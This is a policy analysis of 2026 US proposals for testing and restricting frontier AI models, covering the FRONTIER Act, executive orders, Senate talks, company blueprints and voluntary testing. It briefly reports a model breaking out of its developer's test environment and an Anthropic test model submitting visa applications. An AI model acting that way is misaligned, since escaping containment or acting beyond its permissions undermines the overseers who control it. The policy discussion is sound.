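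The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in the order even on cybersecurity. Developers may refuse to take part, or 30 days may not be enough to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about powerful models in government systems could also attract spies. The order relies on existing funds, so agencies may have to take staff and money from other work.

None of these fixes would settle when the president may restrict a model that is already on sale. Anthropic, while objecting to the June directive, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. An executive order can't create such statutory power, and a later president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

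## Bills in Congress that would write the triggers into law

Congress could give the U.S. approach a stronger legal basis than an executive order by writing the conditions for a review into law, or by telling an agency to define them. Members of both parties proposed such bills in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. It would let an agency decide when a change to a model requires a new risk assessment, but the developer would do the assessment, and no government body would have to test a model before release. The Warner and Hawley–Blumenthal bills would go further by requiring developers to give government testers access to covered models. OpenAI's June blueprint, which is not a bill, makes the clearest call for compulsory government testing of the most capable models.

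### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The draft would cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish a framework for judging whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

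CAISI would license private auditors to check whether each company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years. The draft also called for government and private laboratories to set up test sites for AI models, but its main requirement was an audit of the company's procedures, not a test that a model must undergo before release.

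### What would set off a review under the FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors introduced a revised, narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and impose different duties under different conditions.

| Condition | Who decides whether it is met | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A developer deploys a new frontier model or makes a "substantial modification" to one | The developer, using the Under Secretary's criteria for modifications | The developer publishes a report that includes its risk assessments |
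| A developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The statute sets the amounts | A licensed auditor assesses the company at least every six months |
| A very large developer has a serious incident, or its risks change significantly | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment by a licensed auditor |
| A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | The secretary can suspend or restrict the model |

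The bill's rule on modifications comes closest to letting an agency define when a developer must evaluate a model before deployment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for a substantial modification, which is a significant change in deployment that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Examples of such changes in the bill include adding a feature and releasing the model's weights.

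Suppose a company has sold access to a model for six months and now wants to publish its weights. It would have to release a report on its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the change. It could publish the weights at the same time as the report, before any official had read it.

For new models, Congress itself would set the trigger at more than 10^26 operations of training compute. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the office couldn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

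The licensed auditors would judge whether a company's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, including for models it uses only internally. Between regular reports, an auditor would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Because frontier developers release new models every few months, a model could still go on sale before the next regular report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment before a release, but the bill doesn't require one, and a company wouldn't need the auditor's agreement to release a model.

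The definition of a "large" developer also leaves a gap. A company must have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI before it has to publish a framework and report on the risks of internal use, so a well-funded laboratory that trained a powerful model but sold nothing would not have to do either.

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

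### The emergency power

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is an emergency order that could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model. The commerce secretary could issue one, even before a model's release, after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. The order wouldn't depend on a test, but the secretary would need evidence of the risk, such as an auditor's warning or an incident report. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

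A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could come before any technical assessment. The company could demand a hearing, and the secretary would then have to show adequate evidence at the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would have to make a written finding to issue it and a new one for each renewal. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

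The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to be a response to the directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June. Had the bill been law then, the secretary would have had to state a basis for the order and send Congress a copy within three days.

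The bill might not have prevented that shutdown, though. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so they could have ended before a hearing produced a decision. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and the secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Officials could also cite a different ground, such as ordinary export control, and argue that the bill's procedure didn't apply.

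### Other bills that leave the conditions to agencies

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would instruct an agency more directly. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require the commerce secretary to set thresholds for "which AI models and developers could pose significant national security and public health risks". Crossing a threshold would only require a developer to report certain activity within seven days. It would not trigger a test, though Congress could later add one at the same threshold.

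Moran and Democratic Representative Ted Lieu also proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order them to act after an incident. Both bills were at the introduction stage in August.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a fuller system in which agencies set the conditions. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set "AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires". They would have six months to publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The system is based on how U.S. agencies classify nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, where a higher hazard category brings stricter protections. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal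 examiners do at large banks.

### The Senate proposals and the weeks after the elections

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation on October 7. Under them, NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Systems that "exhibit dangerous capabilities" or could improve themselves in ways that got around safety controls would face "heightened review and oversight". Government and outside testers would examine covered models continuously.

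In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said national security experts might test whether a model could help design a biological weapon, while an outside organisation might test whether agents deceive their operators. This division is a sensible way to use the government's classified knowledge without making its staff do all the testing. But Cantwell's principles contain no legislative text, and they do not specify which capabilities count as dangerous, whether the heightened review must finish before release, or how the government would enforce the result.

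Cantwell wasn't part of the main Senate negotiations. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill for the most advanced models. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of "independent judges".

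*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. The negotiators had published no text, so there was no stated test or standard for using the reported power to block a model.

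On November 19, after the elections, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a basis for legislation. The outline imposes no duties, and with so little of the session left, it is more likely to influence the next Congress than to become law in this one.

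### OpenAI's mandatory test with a deadline

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. OpenAI wants Congress to require the most capable models to "undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release", once the centre has the staff and expertise. Congress would also need to set thresholds for re-evaluating new versions, so that a small update didn't restart the process.

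CAISI would measure what the model could do, test its safeguards and judge the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked people, equipment or time, the developer could "deploy without penalty".

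This would still be a real change from voluntary testing. No covered developer could refuse, and officials would normally learn about a dangerous ability before the public had access to it. Customers and journalists could question the company about the published findings. If the model later caused serious harm, a court could see that CAISI had warned the developer. Khan compares the arrangement to a disclosure rule combined with "a well-funded government red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

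That may be enough for a flaw that the developer can repair after release, but it is much less satisfactory for a catastrophe. If CAISI found that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, a developer that disagreed could publish the finding and release the model anyway. As Khan points out, awarding damages after an attack would not undo it. The weakness is greatest for open weights because nobody can recall them.

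The deadline could also let some models go unevaluated. If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had enough people to test only two, the third company could legally release its model once the deadline passed. Khan objects that the duty is therefore weakest when the agency is most overloaded. A developer might also gain from answering CAISI's questions slowly, unless the law paused the deadline while the agency waited.

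Some deadline is necessary, because officials could otherwise hold a model back indefinitely by not finishing the evaluation. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, but it let the FDA object during the waiting period, and CAISI would have no such right. Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up with releases, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A single extension of fixed length seems the better safeguard, because developers could predict the delay and officials still couldn't block a release by failing to act.

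Anthropic published a proposal modelled on aviation safety eight days after OpenAI published its own. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Both companies accept government evaluation, but they disagree mainly about who decides what to do after a bad result.

### The case for conditional review

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that oversight should depend on the developer's size and the model's power. Republican Representative Scott Franklin said, "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A start-up that adapts a small model for dentists would have no duties under the bill, and officials could focus on the few companies whose models might cause a catastrophe.

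In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Republican Representative Erin Houchin cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week and argued that such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors". An incident is useful as a trigger because it gives officials something specific to investigate. But waiting for an incident can't prevent the first one, so the sponsors also require risk assessments and audits before anything has gone wrong.

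Obernolte and Trahan also argue that a law on such an important technology will last only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This is a fair point against relying on executive orders, which a new president can revoke, but it doesn't show that their conditions are the right ones. Their compromise also leaves out compulsory government testing.

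### Definitions left to agencies

The proposals rely on terms that someone still has to turn into workable tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would check whether risk mitigation is "acceptable", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for weighing, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass casualties. Each auditor would propose its own measures when applying for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about similar companies.

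OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation and liability depend on the term. Khan compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies had to report. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the danger from loss of control or from AI that speeds up its own development.

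Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises emergency powers proposed in California and Congress in the same week of November for assuming that somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe. Without agreement on what evidence justifies using these powers, an official might act too late or shut down a harmless model after an alarming demonstration.

The best argument against putting a precise definition in the statute is that it would soon be out of date. An agency can revise a test when models improve, while Congress may take years to amend a law. The FRONTIER Act also limits the agency's freedom by requiring public notice and comment on its regulations. Khan regards this kind of procedure as protection against capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. That risk is serious here because the developers have much of the expertise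 needed to design the tests.

Leaving the test methods to an agency is therefore reasonable. But Congress could decide the questions that don't depend on the latest benchmark, such as whether an evaluation must finish before release, who can act on a bad result and how a developer can appeal.

### Federal override of state law

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's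 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. None of the three laws requires a government body to test models before release.

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Supporters of such an override, known as preemption, want to spare developers from following several sets of rules for the same model. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

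The FRONTIER Act has a narrower override of state law. It covers only rules for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate child safety, privacy and their own use of AI. The narrower scope won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of the auditing organisation AVERI also welcomed the change and called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", as quoted by Capitol Releases. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules by suing for up to $1 million per day of violation.

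The override covers a narrow subject, but within it states couldn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model or to hand the model over for an outside evaluation of catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't require such an evaluation at the federal level either. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the override.

Khan also warns that a law can switch off state rules before the federal replacement works, as the FRONTIER Act would. Its override of state law has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. The bill bars "new substantive obligations", and a court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force. The sponsors seem to intend the clause to cover existing laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

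*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also objects that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Under the bill, an employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence but would not be protected from being fired for it. Obernolte has a separate bill with Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect such employees, but Congress might not pass the two together.

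Delaying the override until the federal duties apply would close the timing gap while keeping one national standard, but it wouldn't settle whether states may go further. On November 18, California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state, along with emergency powers. If California adopts them and Congress later passes the FRONTIER Act as written, much of the new state law could become unenforceable.

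## The case against mandatory evaluation before release

In May 2026, while the White House was considering a stricter order than the one it issued in June, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said new models might reach the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, reports that free-market think tanks, policy advisers close to the industry and some academics opposed government approval.

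Opponents argue that officials can't judge whether a model is safe, that requiring approval favours large companies, that politicians would abuse the power, and that courts and regulators can deal with harm after release. Most of these arguments are against requiring government approval before release. They have less force against a law that only makes developers hand over a model for testing, because the developer would still decide when to release it.

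### What officials can know

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the centre-right think tank AEI, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Insurers can price car crashes because they know what goes wrong and how often. With generative AI, according to AEI, nobody can list the possible failures, let alone estimate their probability. For example, developers can't eliminate hallucinations, the false answers that models give with confidence, even with full access to their own models. AEI therefore doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe. It says a certificate might reduce some risks but would offer "at most a false sense of security".

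Carpenter (2024), a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, takes a more moderate view. Approval regulation requires a company to run a minimum set of experiments and makes its licence depend on them. A frontier model is harder to define as a product than a drug, and its possible harms are much less certain. Carpenter thinks approval regulation would suit AI poorly if "simplistically applied", but this objection does not rule out a version designed for AI.

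The argument works well against any promise that a model is safe, but less well against a power to block a model because of a specific danger, since officials can act on a failure that testers have found without predicting every other one. The developer also faces the same uncertainty and has a financial interest in releasing the model.

### Large developers and their rivals

AEI also objects that complying before release is expensive and that established companies can afford it more easily than new ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) predicts that labs would compete "less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning". Senator Ted Cruz made a similar case while Maria Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, in remarks the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech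 Takeover of AI*. He preferred laws against specific harms, such as a bill on revenge pornography and sexual deepfakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed mandatory government testing, which makes it easier to understand the suspicion that companies support such rules because they will hurt smaller competitors more. A company may also support a rule because it is sensible.

How much a mandate would favour large companies depends on which models it covers. If it covered only the most capable models, most of the cost would fall on companies that can already pay to train them, though a small laboratory that releases its weights for free might struggle to cover it. Voluntary schemes can also favour large companies, as the White House did when it previewed its framework to selected companies.

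### Political control over releases

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that letting an executive agency decide when a model is safe enough would probably lead to regulatory capture and political interference. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, expects any such power to grow, because "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked".

The Center for Data Innovation cites as an example the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. If the government had been able to delay all the company's commercial releases, it would have had much more power to impose its terms, including terms unrelated to safety.

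Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Cato points out that officials had models withheld and then released again without outsiders learning what had made them too dangerous or what later made them safe enough. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days as director of CAISI, the natural candidate to run a mandatory scheme. Axios says he was reportedly pushed out. Companies can also try to influence officials. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump. If the administration had the power to approve models, such a donation would cast doubt on every decision about OpenAI's models.

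This is the most persuasive of the four arguments, because it would still apply if the tests were excellent. Narrow legal grounds, published reasons and a quick appeal would reduce the danger but not remove it. However, the June action against Anthropic showed that politics can intrude even without a mandate. Anyone who wants less political control over releases has to limit the government's existing powers as well as oppose new ones.

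### Liability and action after release

Cruz has also argued that existing law covers AI. His bill would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. When critics objected to the bill, according to Roll Call, he replied that judges were regularly applying negligence, contract and consumer protection law to AI.

Under negligence law, an injured person must show that a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Developers who may have to pay damages have a reason to test their models without officials choosing the tests, and courts can look at harm that has already happened. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* proposes adding voluntary testing, common standards, information-sharing and "rapid response to concrete threats", and it accepts early access for cyber defenders.

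Liability works best for common harms that money can repair, and less well for catastrophes. If a criminal used an AI model to harm someone, the victim would also have to persuade a court that the developer shared the blame. Congress could combine liability with testing. Senator Josh Hawley supports mandatory testing and also plans a bill on AI companies' liability, according to Roll Call. Testing might make liability work better, because a victim could more easily sue a developer that had ignored a tester's warning.

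### Cruz's objections to the Warner bill

When Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill on September 29, his objections were narrower than those of the think tanks. He objected to the powers of the proposed AI Safety Board, wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and said that Congress shouldn't legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He also mentioned competition with China. But he said he shared the concerns about AI safety, and he was still negotiating his own bill on catastrophic risk.

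Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", which could mean federal judges who review an order to block a model or outside experts who assess the tests. The Senate negotiators were arguing about who should run the tests, which suggests he meant experts. Federal judges have lifetime appointments, so a president would find it hard to pressure them, but they would need expert witnesses to explain the results. Outside experts would understand the results better, though somebody would have to appoint and pay them. Either would address the fear of political control better than a board inside the Commerce Department.

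### What voluntary testing has produced

The main alternative to a mandate is testing by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the U.S. government in 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed too. The agreements provide for tests before and after release and for joint research, but they don't let CAISI delay a release.

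Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require vetting and should build on the existing work of CAISI and CISA.

CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments by then. It has published only some of them, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. Outsiders know roughly how much testing CAISI has done, but not how often it found serious problems, whether developers fixed them, or whether the testing delayed any release.

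UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to update its safeguards, which is the best public evidence that voluntary testing has any effect. But UK AISI had no power to require another test of the final version.

Some opponents of a mandate also dislike the secrecy. *Cato's Londoño* (2026), an August news release from the Cato Institute, predicted that a voluntary, unpublished testing framework wouldn't reassure anyone.

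### The White House accord

President Trump's tone on AI risk changed during the autumn, but he never supported a mandate. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported the next day that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the industry's warnings. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg quoted him on November 19 telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

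On September 29, Trump had lunch with AI executives at the White House and signed a two-page accord with them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, isn't among the six.

The accord describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

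1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

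The accord covers training as well as deployment. This is an advantage over a check just before release, which would have come too late for the summer's testing incidents.

But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". When a reporter asked why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no government body gains access to a model or a say in its release.

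Londoño (2026), in the Cato commentary *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Public opinion may add pressure to do so. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

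### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal work on AI and is named after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

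*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until February 12, 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". Clayton will help run a working group on the September accord, and Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

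The leaders nevertheless warned companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force has no licensing power, but its members have other influence over companies. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the Pentagon is a major technology customer.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

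Private evaluators could provide some independent scrutiny without giving officials control over releases. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, now have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

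Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work, since people inside a company can see how it uses a model long before release. But METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, while bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't legally send them away.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each assessor also works within a scope agreed with the company. That limit may matter more than the redactions, because readers can usually see where a report has been redacted but can't easily tell which questions the assessor had no chance to investigate.

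Private evaluators can't replace government testers where the work depends on classified information, but no politician can use their findings to block a release. Their main weakness is that the company controls their access to its models. Congress could fix this by giving qualified evaluators a legal right to access models and publish their findings, without giving anyone the power to approve models.

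### Whether companies would stay

Sexton, who wants a mandate, objects that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. But OpenAI and Anthropic have so far stayed in theirs through a change of president and a renegotiation, and three more large developers have joined.

AI companies have reasons to stay in voluntary government testing. Government testers may find a dangerous flaw before an attacker does. Leaving would also look bad to customers, investors and a worried public, and it could hurt the company in court if its model later caused harm. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April without any law requiring it to.

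The threat of government action is another reason companies take part in voluntary testing. The Center for American Progress doubts that the federal framework is voluntary, and so does the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Its commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". If companies take part because they fear another directive like the one against Anthropic, voluntary testing may be stable, but it still involves the political pressure that opponents of a mandate want to avoid.

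The record of voluntary testing is also short, and it comes mostly from companies that wanted to cooperate. Some companies don't, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. A developer has the strongest reason to withdraw when it expects a bad result and a rival is about to release a competing model, which is also when the public most needs the test. The incentives to participate are probably strong enough to keep most large American developers in for now, but they are much less reliable for a new developer, a foreign one, or a company in financial trouble.

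### Does release approval restrain speech?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models are information technologies and so have some First Amendment protection. On this view, a "drug-like approval process for speech-generating tools" looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

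Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that Congress could lawfully require approval. They aren't neutral, since they call approval regulation a sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Mark and Scher first separate the parts of an AI system. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people create with a model, but not its weights. They rely mainly on a case from the 1990s, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that this restrained his academic speech, and a district court agreed that software could be speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal as excluding object code, the version of a program that instructs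 a machine but conveys nothing to a human reader. Weights are similar in that respect.

*Bernstein* is weak support for either side, because the case ended without a binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated code as speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. A government could defend a limit on a model's hacking ability in the same way. However, *Corley* concerned a ban on a particular kind of tool, not a rule that everyone must get permission first.

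The second step assumes that a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as classifying AI research, from an "administrative" one, such as a licensing system. To justify a classic restraint, the government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to accept an administrative restraint if it has proper procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out such safeguards for film censorship, requiring the censor to act quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. An authority that could delay a model's release for months under secret criteria would have trouble meeting that standard. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which courts generally couldn't review, might also have trouble meeting it.

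Mark and Scher see administrative law as a bigger obstacle than free speech. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher therefore agree with Ball and Frazier that the executive branch can't create an approval system alone. Even with a new law, agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Mark and Scher consider the due process problems minor, but advise lawmakers to define what right a developer has to build a model and when that right begins.

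No American court has decided whether model weights are speech, whether a licence to release an AI model is a prior restraint, or whether a classified test could provide the necessary safeguards. The June directive against Anthropic might have raised some of these questions, but the government withdrew it within three weeks. A law that required testing but gave the government no veto over release would be easier to defend, although a compulsory waiting period would still delay publication. A challenge from an open-weight developer would probably be the hardest for the government to defeat, because publishing a file for anyone to study is closer to ordinary speech than selling access to a model on a company's servers.

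## One release under the EU and U.S. rules, and the cost in time and staff

How much a review delays a release depends on when it starts and what else the developer still has to do. This section compares the rules using a hypothetical American company that has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The model is very good at finding flaws in software. The company will keep the weights on its own servers and sell access in the EU and the United States from March 1, 2027. A few trusted partners, such as banks and makers of widely used software, will get access on February 1.

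### The EU schedule

The model used 30 times the EU's training compute threshold, so the company knew before training began that the EU duties would apply. If it approved the training run on September 1, 2026, it had to notify the Commission by September 15. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it also needed a finished safety framework by October 13, though an established developer would already have one.

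The company runs lighter evaluations during training and fuller ones as the release approaches. It also needs outside evaluators. If it hasn't arranged for them and publishes a call for evaluators on January 4, the Code's 20 business days end on January 29, which leaves a month for the outside tests.

The model report is due on March 1, the day of release. If the company sends an interim version that day, the full report can follow as late as March 22.

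The choice of early partners could change these dates. Giving a few European banks access in February would probably count as placing the model on the EU market, so the report would be due on February 1. If the early partners were all American, the company could keep the March date. This creates a small but perverse incentive to exclude European organisations from early access, which gives partners a head start on fixing their software.

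### The U.S. schedule

Training compute doesn't matter under Executive Order 14409. The company would ask the government, say in December, whether its model passes the classified cyber threshold. If it does, the government could have access from January 2, 30 days before the partners. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), suggests that developers consider whether to allow for this period in their release schedules. A company that the White House left out of its preview would have to decide without reading the framework, which was still not public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

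Some industry officials wanted to cut the review period in the May draft from 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A 90-day review ending on February 1 would have started on November 3, and a 14-day review on January 18.

If Senator Warner's September bill were law, the company would have to give the new AI Safety Board access 45 days before the public release, by January 15. If "release" included the partners' early access, the deadline would be December 18.

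His July bill instead counts its 21 days back from the model's introduction into interstate or foreign commerce, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Selling access to a bank in another state is interstate commerce, so the deadline would probably be 21 days before that sale, on January 11, rather than 21 days before the public release, on February 8.

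### Refusals, bad results and late reviewers

If the company refuses to take part, it can still release the model under the executive order, at the risk that the Commerce Department uses export controls as it did against Fable 5. In the EU it can lawfully refuse to sign the Code, but ignoring the underlying legal duties could cost it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Roll Call's account of Warner's September bill mentions no penalty. The July bill's fines start at $100,000 a day, but a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the minimum fine would barely affect its decision.

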